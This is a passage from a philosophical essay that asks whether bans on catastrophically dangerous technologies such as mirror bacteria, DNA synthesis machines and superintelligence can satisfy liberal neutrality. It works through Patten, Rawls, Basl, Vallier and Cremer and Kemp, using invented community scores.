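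| Community | Central projects the ban removes | Score without the ban | Score with the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0% | 0.605 | 0.951 | +0.346 |
| City | 5% | 0.605 | 0.904 | +0.299 |
| Research | 30% | 0.605 | 0.666 | +0.061 |
| Transhumanist | 50% | 0.605 | 0.476 | −0.129 |
| Accelerationist | 90% | 0.605 | 0.095 | −0.510 |

A community that loses a share L of its projects is better off with the ban as long as

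(1 − L) × 0.951 > 0.605,

which is true when L is below about 36 percent.

The ban is not neutral in effect by Patten's formula if the baseline is the world without it, because the farmers gain a great deal and the accelerationists lose most of what they had. Permitting the technology, however, looks perfectly neutral, since everyone scores 0.605.

The picture changes if the baseline is the world before the invention. Assume that this world carried no comparable risk, and that the projects which the ban now forbids were simply impossible then. The farmers would have scored 1 and the accelerationists 0.1. Permission moves the farmers down from 1 to 0.605 and the accelerationists up from 0.1 to 0.605, which is about as uneven as a policy can be. The ban moves the farmers from 1 to 0.951 and the accelerationists from 0.1 to 0.095. In fact it lowers every community's score by the same 4.9 percent,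 because the only thing that has changed for any of them is the small risk that remains. So the same ban, with the same consequences, is badly unequal from one baseline and exactly proportional from the other. (An accelerationist could object that working toward the technology was already part of her life before anyone had it, in which case her earlier score was higher than 0.1 and the ban does cost her something.)

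The table also shows two different complaints. The research community gains the least of the communities that gain at all, and it may well resent giving up 30 percent of its work so that farmers can be safer without giving up anything. But by its own standards it is still slightly better off with the ban than without it. It can complain about how the authority has shared out the benefits, but not that the ban has set back its way of life overall. The transhumanists and accelerationists can make that second complaint, because for them the added safety does not make up for the lost projects, even though they value their survival as much as anyone.

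The line between these complaints depends heavily on the yearly risk without a ban. If that risk were 0.2 percent, a community would lose outright once the ban removed about 5 percent of its projects, and even the city would be about as well off as without the ban. If the risk were 3 percent, a community would lose outright only once the ban removed about 77 percent of its projects, and the transhumanists would gain. The ban would leave the accelerationists better off only if the yearly risk were more than about 4.6 percent. A dispute about whether a community is a victim of the ban can therefore be a dispute about how dangerous the technology is, which is a matter for evidence and has little to do with neutrality.

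The result also depends on the choice of 50 years. Over 10 years the line falls to about 9 percent, so the research community also loses, and over a century it rises to about 60 percent, so the transhumanists gain. This is slightly awkward for transhumanists, because those who are young and expect to live for centuries have good reason to judge the ban over the longer period and accept it, unlike those who are too old to wait.

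### What the example leaves out

The model's scores don't show which community is endangering the others. They count the projects that permission allows as a benefit to the accelerationists, and count the resulting risk equally against everyone, including the farmers, who did nothing to cause it. Most people would think the source of the danger highly relevant to whether the accelerationists have been treated unfairly, because a loss seems easier to justify to someone whose own activity caused it.

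It is also unclear whether the scores measure the same thing in different communities. A research group that loses 30 percent of its projects may have lost a few side interests, or it may have lost the one question that gave the rest their point. We have no common unit for comparing that loss with the loss of half of a transhumanist's hopes. Somebody also has to decide which projects are central. If the communities decide, they have a reason to exaggerate whenever a high score might win them an exemption. If the authority decides, it has to judge what matters in other people's lives, which neutrality was supposed to let it avoid.

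The model also assumes that a catastrophe would end every community alike, though a remote village might survive one, and it treats death as no worse than the end of a community's projects. It leaves out the technology's possible benefits to health or safety and the inspections a ban would require. Counting those benefits would usually make the ban look worse, while giving extra weight to death would make it look better. It is hard to say which correction would be larger, and the answer probably depends on the technology.

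Even so, neutrality does not require equal scores. The authority could equalize scores by permitting the technology, which would leave everyone at 0.605 but lower the scores of three of the five communities. It could also keep the ban and forbid the farmers 90 percent of what they care about, which would bring them down to the accelerationists' 0.095, but that would be spiteful and pointless.

### Unequal effects as evidence

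Two authorities might ban the same DNA synthesis machine for different reasons. The members of one have read convincing evidence that it could be used to start a pandemic, while the members of the other find transhumanists repulsive and have been looking for an excuse. The two bans have identical effects on every community, so we cannot tell from the effects which authority is biased. An authority can also be biased without causing any unequal effect. For example, it might outlaw a technique out of pure contempt for transhumanists when they had already given it up.

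Still, a lopsided burden is some evidence of bias, because people who dislike a community are more likely than impartial people to pass laws that hurt it. The evidence is weaker when the danger itself explains the pattern. If the authority forbids every activity that could release a lethal organism, and the burden falls on the communities that engage in those activities, the burden is little evidence of bias. The evidence would be stronger if the authority closed the transhumanists' laboratory and left an equally dangerous one open in the city.

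Freeman takes a similar view of religion. He reports that liberals consider a law legitimate if its aims are neutral and it serves a proper purpose of the state, even when it burdens some believers more than others. But he adds that exceptional burdens raise a question of fairness. A school or an army may forbid all headgear without mentioning any religion, and most people will barely notice, yet the rule seems unfair to members of minority religions for whom the headgear has great significance. The burden is a reason to ask whether the school needs such a broad rule, but it does not by itself show that the rule is unjustified, since a rule against loose headgear near machinery might burden the same people and be entirely justified.

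A security floor deserves the same kind of scrutiny, and more of it where the loss is greater. A general account of the danger is probably enough for the city, which gives up a twentieth of its projects, but the authority ought to show the accelerationists its evidence and explain why a narrower rule would not be safe enough. If it can do this, the size of their loss, which was the reason for the closer scrutiny, is not a further argument that the ban is biased. They would have to show a fault in the authority's reasons or in how it treats them compared with other communities.

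## Neutrality of justification: whether safety is a reason everyone can accept

An authority that bans DNA synthesis machines can give every community the same reason: somebody could use one to start a pandemic, which would kill people who had nothing to do with the machine. The authority doesn't have to claim that farming is a better life than transhumanism. Most liberals who believe in neutrality care more about this feature of a law than about its effects. The ban's supporters can therefore defend it with a short argument:

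1. A coercive rule is legitimate only if its justification does not rank conceptions of the good.
2. Preventing mass death is a justification of that kind.
3. That justification supports this ban.

If the premises are true, the ban is neutral in the way that matters for legitimacy, even though the accelerationists lose nearly everything under it.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, holds that people who exercise political power over others should offer reasons that the others might reasonably accept. He calls this the criterion of reciprocity. Servetus, who was burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva, could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but he could not have accepted Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen, because they depended on Calvin's theology. A secular argument that some way of life is degrading also fails the criterion. So even if a philosopher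 showed that immortality would be tedious, an authority could not ban life extension for that reason. Nor could transhumanists demand public money for it because a philosopher had shown that posthuman lives would be better.

If neutrality were an important requirement that sometimes gives way to others, the ban would be easier to defend, since few things have a better claim to override neutrality than preventing mass death. It is more revealing to ask whether the ban can meet a neutrality requirement that allows no exceptions.

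### Basl's principle

In *State Neutrality and the Ethics of Human Enhancement Technologies* (2010), the philosopher John Basl applies neutrality of justification to technologies that would greatly amplify people's physical and mental capacities, extend their lives, or let them exist partly in digital form. Ethicists had already written a good deal about whether such enhancements are wrong. Basl asks which of their objections a government may act on, because an action can be wrong even if the state has no legitimate reason to forbid it.

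According to Basl's principle, a policy is neutral in its justification if and only if it is "consistent with all reasonable conceptions of the good embedded in a liberal society". The state may always appeal to core liberal values, such as freedom and equality, and to primary goods. It may ignore unreasonable conceptions, such as racist ones or those that contradict well-founded empirical results. Citizens also need not agree on why a policy is good. In Basl's example, some citizens might support a higher tax on companies that emit carbon because it would improve relations with other countries, while others, who don't care about that, might support it because it would encourage research and add to human knowledge. If both groups can accept the tax for their own reasons, it is neutral. If they disagree about how high it should be, the neutral tax is whatever increase they agree on.

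Basl assumes that the state should neither fund nor regulate enhancement research without a neutral reason for doing so. Funding takes money from taxpayers by force, and regulation restricts researchers' autonomy, so both need a justification, while leaving people alone does not. He takes this default from the philosopher Harry Brighouse and admits that not everyone shares it, and that a different default could radically change which policies are legitimate.

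The risk of catastrophe gives the state a neutral justification for a ban, because people with very different ideals have reason to avoid catastrophe. Basl's examples are an engineered organism that wipes out huge populations directly or by destroying their food, self-replicating nanobots that turn all matter into "grey goo", and similar disasters from artificial intelligence. Basl thinks supporters of the research can also appeal to the benefits of enhancement, because people of almost every outlook welcome longer lives, more social contact and better access to knowledge, other things being equal.

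The state cannot restrict enhancement on the ground that it amounts to "playing God." Some people believe that God set the boundaries between species and that engineers should not cross them, or that only God should direct evolution. Atheists reject these beliefs, and so might other believers, who may think God wants people to make the most of their capacities. Basl excludes several secular objections for the same reason. Reasonable people disagree about whether enhancement is repugnant, unnatural, arrogant or contrary to human dignity, so the state cannot restrict it on any of these grounds.

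Basl's discussion of laboratory animals also applies to accelerationism. An experiment that gave rabbits human mental capacities might also give them the moral status of humans, and we might not notice because rabbits have few ways to tell us. Basl argues that the state cannot act on this worry, since citizens disagree about whether such status comes from mental capacities or from belonging to a particular species. It can act on the less controversial point that an animal with a greater capacity to suffer needs more protection from pain. By the same reasoning, an authority could not justify permitting a dangerous technology on the grounds that it would create successor minds whose lives matter as much as ours, or justify banning it on the grounds that such minds would be worthless. Accelerationists who care mainly about those minds would need to offer the public some other reason.

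Basl does not try to settle whether enhancement research should go ahead. He says neutralism is not meant to determine whether we should expect the best or the worst from these technologies, and he establishes only that both sides may appeal to the harms and benefits. This limits how far his argument can support a particular ban. If Basl is right, preventing mass death is an acceptable reason for a law, but it may still be outweighed.

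Basl's formula also differs from the test he uses to reach his verdicts. The formula requires a policy to be consistent with every reasonable conception of the good. A ban on superintelligence is inconsistent with wanting intelligence to grow as fast as possible, so if that conception is reasonable, the ban fails, however good the reason for it. But Basl reaches his verdicts by asking whether people with different outlooks could recognize the reason for a policy, and the ban passes that test. The second test is more sensible, because the formula, taken literally, would let any reasonable group defeat a law by building its ideal around whatever the law forbids.

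### Wanting to survive on different terms

Liberals accept the prevention of harm to others more readily than almost any other reason for a law. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, points out that the best-known critics of bioenhancement make little use of this reason in their main arguments. They object that enhancement is unnatural, compromises human nature, alienates people from their authentic selves, or expresses ingratitude and a wish for mastery. None of these objections clearly identifies a harm to anyone but the person who chooses the enhancement. Douglas then suggests several ways enhancement could harm others. Enhanced soldiers might kill more effectively, and enhanced students might outcompete their classmates. Enhanced people might pressure everyone else to follow them, or lose their sympathy for those who did not. Beings with far greater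 capacities than ours might even be entitled to set up political institutions too complex for ordinary humans to take part in.

Some of these harms would be a poor basis for a security floor. Douglas imagines a student, Jane, who cannot afford the latest textbook and takes a drug that improves her thinking. Her classmates do worse by comparison, but their advantage was arguably already unfair, so it isn't obvious that she has any reason to spare them this harm. We need a view about fairness to decide whether the harm counts. It takes much less argument to show that mass death among outsiders counts. Rawls includes the common defense and domestic tranquility among the values that any citizen can appeal to, and he regards political society as continuing indefinitely. An authority can therefore treat preventing catastrophe as part of its job, whatever anyone believes about the good life.

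But people who want to survive may want other things too, and be willing to risk their lives for them. Suppose a technology carries a one-time chance p of killing everyone, and a community cannot pursue a share L of its central projects without it. If we again multiply its chance of survival by the share of its projects that remain possible, permission gives it 1 − p and a ban gives it 1 − L. By its own standards, the community does better with permission whenever

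p < L.

All five groups value survival, but they differ widely in how much risk they would accept. If the shares are the same as in the fifty-year example, the farmers would accept no risk, the city up to 5 percent, the researchers up to 30 percent, the transhumanists up to 50 percent and the accelerationists up to 90 percent.

Rawls's critics raised a similar problem about primary goods. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which takes away all knowledge of their personal characteristics and conceptions of the good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). He assumes that they would want more primary goods rather than fewer. Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism* summarizes objections that Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel made in 1973, that primary goods favor some aims over others. Schwartz thought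 that a society built on a preference for more wealth would be unacceptable to someone who discovered that she was a socialist. Nagel thought that the concept of primary goods favors individualistic aims over those that depend on relationships between people.

Schwartz's socialist values labor rather than wealth. According to Vidu's master's thesis, Schwartz did not think the socialist could solve her problem by giving up part of her share, because life in such a society would still expose her to envy and temptation and make it harder to form strong ties of affection. Kymlicka thinks such criticisms misinterpret liberal theory. In Vidu's summary, Kymlicka replies that people can use their share for any way of life, give it up, or join with others in a communal life. This reply works less well for safety, because an accelerationist cannot exchange her extra safety for permission to build.

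Rawls gave his own reply in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). As Vidu explains it, he treated a person's conception of the good, like her sex, class or race, as the result of accidental circumstances. Anyone who knew her own conception while choosing principles could also bend them in her favor. It is therefore fair to keep everyone ignorant of their conceptions, even if the chosen principles suit some people better than others.

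Suppose people behind the veil had to choose between permission and a ban based on how well each community could live by its ideals. In the fifty-year example, every community scores 0.605 under permission, while scores under the ban range from 0.951 for the farmers to 0.095 for the accelerationists. Someone equally likely to belong to any of the five communities would expect a score of 0.618 under the ban, barely better than under permission. Someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would choose permission. If 80 percent of people lived in the city and 5 percent in each of the other communities, the expected score under the ban would be 0.832, and the ban would look like the easy choice to anyone who went by the average.

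Rawls would not let people behind the veil judge this way. He has them compare shares of primary goods, and by that measure the ban takes one technology from the accelerationists and leaves them their votes, income and almost all their liberties. Schwartz and Nagel, however, disputed whether primary goods are the right measure. Rawls can reply that nobody chose the measure to help farmers, but he has not shown that it captures what an accelerationist loses.

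### Whose idea of a catastrophe

The arguments so far suggest that an appeal to safety favors cautious communities, but *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) argues that the most influential work on existential risk has the opposite bias. The paper examines Bostrom's definition of existential risks as those that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom explains that potential largely in terms of technological maturity, which is roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, an outcome the farming community would regard as a success.

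Cremer and Kemp trace the definition of existential risk to a combination of beliefs that few people share: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist; and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk more abstractly, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Cremer and Kemp reply that we have to decide what humanity's potential is before we can say what threatens it.

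If an authority adopted Bostrom's definition, it might have to promote technology as well as restrict it. Cremer and Kemp point out that slowing technological progress is itself a risk for a transhumanist who believes humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits. The authority could then treat a peaceful but technologically static world as something to prevent, and the farmers, rather than the transhumanists, would object that its justification wasn't neutral.

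A security floor that aims only to prevent mass death avoids most of this criticism. Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree that extinction is bad, though people disagree much more about which futures are worth protecting. People can also oppose extinction for different reasons. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, argues that it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the risks of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. Drafters of a security floor would be wise to do the same and to avoid words like "potential".

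### How much risk is too much

Even if everyone agrees that mass death is bad, they still have to decide how great a risk of it to accept. Cremer and Kemp complain that the usual definitions of existential risk leave this threshold unclear, but a security floor has to set one, at least implicitly. Whether a rule forbids any technology with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe or more than a one-in-a-million chance, it implies a judgment about how much opportunity to give up for safety.

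An authority might try to avoid choosing a rate by refusing every serious risk, whatever the benefits, which Douglas calls the strong precautionary principle. He thinks Neil Manson and Cass Sunstein have a devastating objection to it. If we apply the principle only to the policy we are considering, we may reject that policy and end up with something more dangerous. If we apply it to every option, including the status quo, it may rule them all out. The ban itself could lead to deaths if the research it stops would have cured a disease. Weaker versions require us to take uncertain risks into account, or put the burden of proof on people who want to take them, but they don't settle how much risk to accept once both sides have presented their evidence.

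Basl's carbon tax example suggests that the authority should adopt whatever level everyone agrees on. Among communities that would accept risks of 0, 5, 30, 50 and 90 percent, everyone would agree to forbid a technology only if its risk were above 90 percent, and to permit one only if it had no risk. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the default. If permission is the default, as Basl assumes, the authority would have to allow a technology with a 60 percent chance of killing everybody. If prohibition is the default, it would have to forbid anything with the slightest chance of catastrophe.

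Basl's reason for his default is also weaker here than in most of the cases he discusses. Regulation restricts researchers' autonomy, but a lethal accident would end their neighbors' autonomy. It is reasonable to ask critics to justify interfering with a man who wants to improve his own memory, but if he wants to keep a virus that could kill everyone in the next village, the villagers can reasonably ask him to justify that first.

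Separating the risks that people take from those they impose seems more promising. Each community could decide how much risk to accept within its borders, but risks that cross them would have to be ones that outsiders could reasonably accept. This favors caution without ranking farming above discovery, and it would equally protect the researchers from a farming practice that might start an epidemic. It cannot give every outsider a veto, because some people would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk. The authority could instead start from the level of risk to bystanders that it already tolerates from dams and chemical plants, and require a lower probability of harm where more people could die. Nobody chose that level with transhumanists in mind, though it may partly reflect the tastes of the majority.

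Rawls expects reasonable people to balance political values differently. He asks them to work out the balance within a conception of justice, without letting their religion or philosophy covertly distort it. The only sign of distortion he recognizes is an unreasonable balance. This presumably excludes thresholds of zero and 60 percent but leaves a wide range between them. No threshold in that range suits everyone equally or follows from premises that everyone shares, but the authority can still choose one without ranking conceptions of the good, for example through a fair vote on public evidence.

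The safety argument therefore succeeds for technologies that are clearly very dangerous. When a technology's risk is close to the limit of what is acceptable, the argument shows only that a ban is one of several reasonable choices. A technology-centered community that is outvoted in such a case can truthfully say that people with much less at stake set the limit.

### Whether an accelerationist can veto the ban

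Philosophers disagree about what it takes to justify a law to the people who were outvoted. On a consensus account, citizens must be able to share the reasons for the law. On a convergence account, each citizen must have sufficient reason to accept the law, but the reasons may differ from person to person.

Rawls gives the best-known consensus account. If officials and citizens have all offered reasons that satisfy reciprocity, the law the majority prefers binds even those who think a different law would be more reasonable. The accelerationists can share the reason for the ban, since a pandemic would kill them too, though they give it less weight than others do. Rawls also criticizes groups that stay loyal to a constitution only while their doctrine keeps its numbers and influence. The accelerationists could answer that he is describing groups whose liberties are fully secure, and that he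 does not expect anyone to endanger their own doctrine. They are complaining about losing a liberty, which could happen even if they kept all their followers.

Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend convergence. In *Liberal Neutrality: A Compelling and Radical Principle*, Gaus notes that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality, but there is considerable confusion about what it is. In *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality*, Vallier (2012) proposes that a neutral law is one that is publicly justified. He thinks that respecting people as free and equal means not compelling them to act against their own best reasoning, so we may coerce someone only if she has sufficient reason, from her own perspective, to comply. He agrees that a law need not have equal effects, but he advises us to "follow the whiner" by examining people's objections to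 a law. If an objection is strong and epistemically justified, he thinks we must reform or revoke the law.

This seems to give the accelerationists a veto. An accelerationist might accept the evidence that a technology carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and still prefer a world that permits it, because it matters to 90 percent of what she lives for. Her reasoning contains no obvious mistake. If she denied that the technology was dangerous, scientists might be able to show that her objection was unjustified, but she agrees with them about the facts.

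However, she should consider that a successful veto would also allow other people's dangerous experiments, including those of people whose aims she despises. A general rule against imposing catastrophic risks would protect her from these. A disaster in any community could end her own project, so she might prefer the rule to letting everyone run such risks. Whether she does depends on the size of the danger and the kind of disaster. In the fifty-year example, the ban leaves the accelerationists better off only if the yearly risk without it is more than about 4.6 percent. And an accelerationist with no particular loyalty to biology might consider it a good outcome if AI replaced humanity and went on growing.

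The authority can also try to persuade her by arguing from her own premises. Rawls calls this "conjecture" and insists that people who use it say openly that they do not hold those premises. It should work with transhumanists who agree with Bostrom that their project depends on global security, but it is less likely to work with someone who wants the technology whether or not humanity survives it.

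A more serious problem for the accelerationist's veto is that her neighbors would have one too. If the farmers march on her laboratory to shut it down, an authority that permits her work will have to send guards to stop them. The farmers may have no reason, from their own perspective, to accept this, since the technology brings them only danger. If any strong and justified objection defeats a law, the accelerationist can defeat the ban and the farmers can defeat the legal protection of her laboratory. They would then have to settle the matter by fighting, which the common authority was supposed to prevent.

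Basl's default, that leaving people alone needs no justification, is hard to defend when an activity could kill the people who object to it. A defender of convergence therefore cannot easily answer the farmers by saying that the activity is private. Convergence gives the accelerationists a strong case against a ban that rests on weak evidence or forbids more than the danger requires, but not a veto over a ban on something that would probably kill their neighbors.

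### Testing for a pretext

People who despise transhumanists have reason to defend a ban by citing safety rather than admitting their contempt. Rawls requires those who exercise political power to believe sincerely that the reasons they would offer are sufficient. Sincerity is hard to check, but we can ask whether the ban's supporters would lift it if the technology became safe.

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria said they would change their minds if they saw compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support, as well as agreement about safety, before the ban is lifted. A public that believed superintelligence was safe might still oppose it because it found superhuman minds repugnant or thought that people ought to die at a natural age. Safety alone would not justify keeping the ban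 on those grounds. The signatories could defend the requirement for public support in other ways, for example as a check on experts who might be mistaken, or because a change that affects everyone should have everyone's consent. These are respectable reasons, but they go beyond the argument that the ban is needed to prevent mass death.

Mixed motives do not necessarily make a ban a pretext. Several religious leaders signed the statement, and some of them may well think that building superintelligence is playing God. Rawls allows people to bring religious convictions into politics if, in due course, they also give political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement did this, even though they emphasized the religious roots of their views. If there is good evidence that a technology could kill millions, a ban on it does not become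 illegitimate because some supporters would have voted for it anyway. Their motives matter more when the evidence is weak and dislike would explain the ban better than fear does. Anyone can claim that they would lift a ban, so whether they will write into the law what evidence would end it and when somebody must review it is more informative.

We can also ask whether the ban's supporters tolerate equal dangers elsewhere. The United States Supreme Court made such a comparison in 1993, when it struck down a Florida city's rules against a religion's animal sacrifices. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp put much the same question to researchers on existential risk, who seemed unwilling to stop or delay AI but were often willing to stop risky biological research. Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument that biology was easier to stop. They suggested that AI is central to the future these researchers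 want, while experiments that alter pathogens are not. Many people who worry about extinction have since called for a ban on superintelligence, so their criticism fits the field less well than it did, but it shows that the comparison can reveal favoritism toward a technology as well as prejudice against one.

One activity can be easier to justify than another that is equally dangerous. A hospital that stores lethal viruses to make vaccines may endanger its neighbors as much as a transhumanist laboratory does, but its vaccines may also save many of them. An authority may take that into account. But if it counts the hospital's work as a public benefit and dismisses the transhumanists' pursuit of a longer life as a private hobby, it is ranking conceptions of the good. The comparison is easier when two groups are doing the same thing. If an authority closes the transhumanists' laboratory while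 its own army works on the same organism, it has to explain the difference. Much better containment might justify it, but the majority's admiration for soldiers would not. If the authority has no good explanation, it can close the army's laboratory too, and it probably should if the danger is real.

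## Neutrality of treatment: whether a ban singles out some ways of life

A government can favor one group for reasons other than admiring it. Patten imagines legislators who do not know whether the majority's religion is true, but make it the official religion because they expect citizens to respect a state that shares their faith. They want an effective state, which people of any faith can value, so their reason passes the test of justification. Yet a state church seems a very clear case of taking sides. It fails the test of effect, but so does almost every other policy, and Patten wanted a test that would rule out a state church while still allowing freedom of religion.

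### Equal inputs and unequal results

He proposes looking at the policy itself, rather than at the intentions behind it or its results. The state violates neutrality of treatment when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. A policy accommodates a conception if we would expect the policy to make that conception more successful, given the other things its followers need.

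This definition refers to outcomes, so Patten has to show that we can measure the state's inputs separately from the results. He compares the state to a philanthropist funding two worthy projects, who could give each whatever sum would make them about equally successful or give both the same sum. If the state taxes the goods that one way of life uses at 15 percent and the goods that another uses at 25 percent, its inputs are unequal and it treats the second worse, even if legislators think equally well of both and nobody changes his way of life because of the difference.

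In another of Patten's examples, a local authority that has never allowed team sports on its field decides to let any group sign up to play whatever sport it likes. Many local people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The new policy makes softball much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier, so its effect on realizability is unequal. But the cricketers have the same right to the field as everyone else, and Patten thinks most people would agree that the authority has not taken sides.

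Castiglione (2018), in *Beyond "basic liberal proceduralism"*, doubts that the separation can be complete. He thinks officials need to understand a conception of the good partly from the inside to know what would accommodate it, and to pay some attention to effects to know whether they have succeeded. This seems right about a technology ban. An official who knew nothing about mirror cells might suppose that a ban on them meant the same loss for a drug chemist and a would-be cell builder, one line of research each.

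### The lacrosse tax

Patten cares about equal inputs because he thinks people have an interest in self-determination, the ability to pursue and fulfill the conception of the good they actually hold. In his view, the state cannot guarantee that everyone will succeed, but it owes everyone a fair opportunity.

Suppose a local authority uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. People who don't care about lacrosse then have to pay for other people's hobby. Now suppose the authority builds nothing and instead puts a special tax on lacrosse. It chose lacrosse because enthusiasts are keen enough to keep playing and paying the tax, not because it disapproves of the game. It spends the money on public education, which everyone needs and which Patten counts among the goods essential to just background conditions. The tax still seems unfair,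 because there is no good reason why lacrosse players in particular should pay for public education.

The tax on lacrosse applies the same law to everyone, since anyone who plays would owe it and anyone can avoid it by taking up another sport. Defenders of a technology ban sometimes point out that the farmers may not build mirror cells either, which is true but no better an answer than telling lacrosse players that tennis players would also have to pay if they switched. According to Patten, the tax places a special burden on something that only some people value. An income tax also leaves people with less to spend on their aims, but it doesn't single out any particular aim.

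He allows that the limits on lacrosse players "might not be unfair at all" if they were somehow essential to establishing just background conditions. But the game has no essential connection with justice, so the authority cannot rely on this exception.

### Which parts of a ban are essential

The protection that a security floor provides, such as safety from an engineered pandemic, is what Patten calls a generic benefit. A city that sends fire engines to a synagogue helps the congregation but remains neutral, because it provides the same service to everyone else and everyone presumably wants it. Unlike the fire service, which everyone pays for, a technology ban places nearly all of its burden on the few people who would have used the technology. By the formula alone, the ban is less accommodating of accelerationists than of farmers.

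The authority cannot avoid this result just by rewording the ban. "Nobody may release an organism that could kill millions" sounds like the open field, and "nobody may build a mirror cell" sounds like the lacrosse tax. But a town could describe its lacrosse tax as a tax on all games played with a net on a stick. A general description helps only if it names the feature that gives the authority its reason to act.

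So the case for the ban depends on Patten's exception, which has two conditions. First, safety from catastrophe must be part of just background conditions. That is hard to deny if public education is part of them, since people need to be alive to go to school. Second, this particular limit must be essential to that safety. The lacrosse tax fails the equivalent test, because schools can get money from people other than lacrosse players. But if a laboratory is the source of the danger, nothing the farmers could give up would substitute for closing it, so a ban on the dangerous activity itself falls under the exception.

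The exception does not automatically cover the rest of the law. Nobody can make mirror bacteria without creating the danger, so a rule against making them qualifies. A rule against the last steps before a living cell probably qualifies too, if inspectors could not otherwise stop someone from making one. A rule against all work on mirror-image molecules would not qualify, because chemists can make drugs from them without making anything alive. If the authority paid its inspectors by taxing laboratories that had already given up the forbidden work, that tax would have the same fault as the lacrosse tax, because the money could come from anybody.

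A reduction in risk can also be essential even when no particular ban is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the authority can accept a 0.3 percent chance of a pandemic each year, and that the transhumanists' laboratories and the farmers' poultry each contribute 0.2 percent, for a total of about 0.4 percent. Closing the laboratories or getting rid of the poultry would bring the total down to 0.2 percent. If each community instead cut its own risk by a quarter, the total would fall to the acceptable 0.3 percent. An authority that closes the laboratories and leaves the farms alone treats the transhumanists much as the town treated the lacrosse players, because it places the whole burden of a common need on one group when others could have contributed. If the laboratories contribute 2 percent and the poultry 0.01 percent, the authority has no such choice. Most technologies that people have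 proposed banning are more like this second case, but the point matters wherever several ordinary activities add up to a serious danger.

Where the exception applies, it is slightly unclear whether Patten should call the ban neutral, or non-neutral but fair. His 2012 formula suggests that it is non-neutral but fair. His later work suggests that it is neutral, because there he measures accommodation from "an appropriate baseline" that reflects fair opportunity for self-determination. Either way, the transhumanists have no complaint of unfair treatment about the part of the ban that the exception covers.

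### Commitments that weigh more

Patten thinks the state has a weighty reason to treat conceptions of the good equally, but that other reasons can outweigh it. How easily they do so depends on how much a policy reduces people's opportunity to live by their conception, how important the policy's purpose is, and whether the state could achieve that purpose without departing from neutrality. So a rule might be justified even if the exception does not cover it. For example, if officials had two weeks to stop an outbreak and therefore banned somewhat more than necessary, the ban would treat some chemists unequally but might still be the right decision.

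A ban can reduce people's opportunities beyond the activities it forbids. Patten observes that when a policy persuades some people to give up a way of life, it may become more expensive for those who remain, and its institutions may weaken. If half the members of a research community left after a ban, the other half would have fewer colleagues and less equipment, even for research that was still legal.

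Neutrality also weighs more where a commitment is special to the person who holds it. Patten gives three things that can make it so, without claiming to have a full account:

- It may be so central that losing it would upset many of the person's other aims.
- It may be non-negotiable, so that someone who failed to honor it would feel she had broken an obligation or betrayed an important relationship.
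- It may affect whether other people respect her as a full member of society, as the right to marry does for gay and lesbian couples.

His examples are mostly religion, morality, art, sexuality, family, friendship and culture, and he does not mention science or technology. In *Equal Recognition*, a reply to four critics of his book of the same name, Patten (2015) ranks some of these. Religion and conscience carry the most weight because they claim authority over what a person does. Culture shares some of their features, so it carries less weight than they do but more than an ordinary taste.

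Commitments to technology can clearly be central to a person's life. A scientist may have chosen her friends, her city and the size of her family to suit her research. It is less clear how many of these commitments are non-negotiable. I expect most scientists whose field closed would feel grief, as if they had lost a career, rather than the guilt of breaking a vow. But someone who believes, as Andreessen does, that slowing AI kills the people it could have saved may feel bound in conscience to go on. An aging transhumanist may object because she wants to stay alive, which is hardly a matter of taste, although a ban would take away a chance of rescue rather than protection she already had. A ban justified by the danger of a virus is not disrespectful to transhumanists, but one also justified by calling their ambitions inhuman would be.

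It therefore seems sensible to judge commitments by the role they play in someone's life, not by whether they are religious or technological. Some technological commitments are special by this standard, but a hobbyist's fondness for her DNA synthesis machine probably is not, and neither is an engineer's attachment to a job he does for the salary.

This matters less for the core of the ban than for its edges, where the authority is tempted to forbid a little extra for convenience. Even for religion, Patten would allow a policy that denies people a fair opportunity if it is the least burdensome way to achieve some compelling purpose. Preventing mass death is such a purpose, and a catastrophe would also end the farmers' families and faith. At the edges, convenience may be a good enough reason to take away a pastime, but not to take away what people have organized their lives around.

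### Who decides what is essential

Patten's exception gives great power to whoever decides which limits justice requires. An authority might believe that a good human life has a natural length and that just institutions should protect people's chance to lead one. It could then describe a ban on life extension as essential to just background conditions, and treat all communities equally within that limit.

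In *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, Lister (2015) raises this difficulty about Patten's theory in general. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value because it follows from a deeper value, fair opportunity for self-determination, which is not itself meant to be neutral. Lister asks what stops a perfectionist, who thinks the state should take account of which lives are better, from starting with a different deeper value, such as a fair opportunity to flourish. He suspects that Patten's theory has to rest on neutrality of justification. In his view, the example of the state church shows that acceptable reasons are not enough for neutrality, but not that they are unnecessary.

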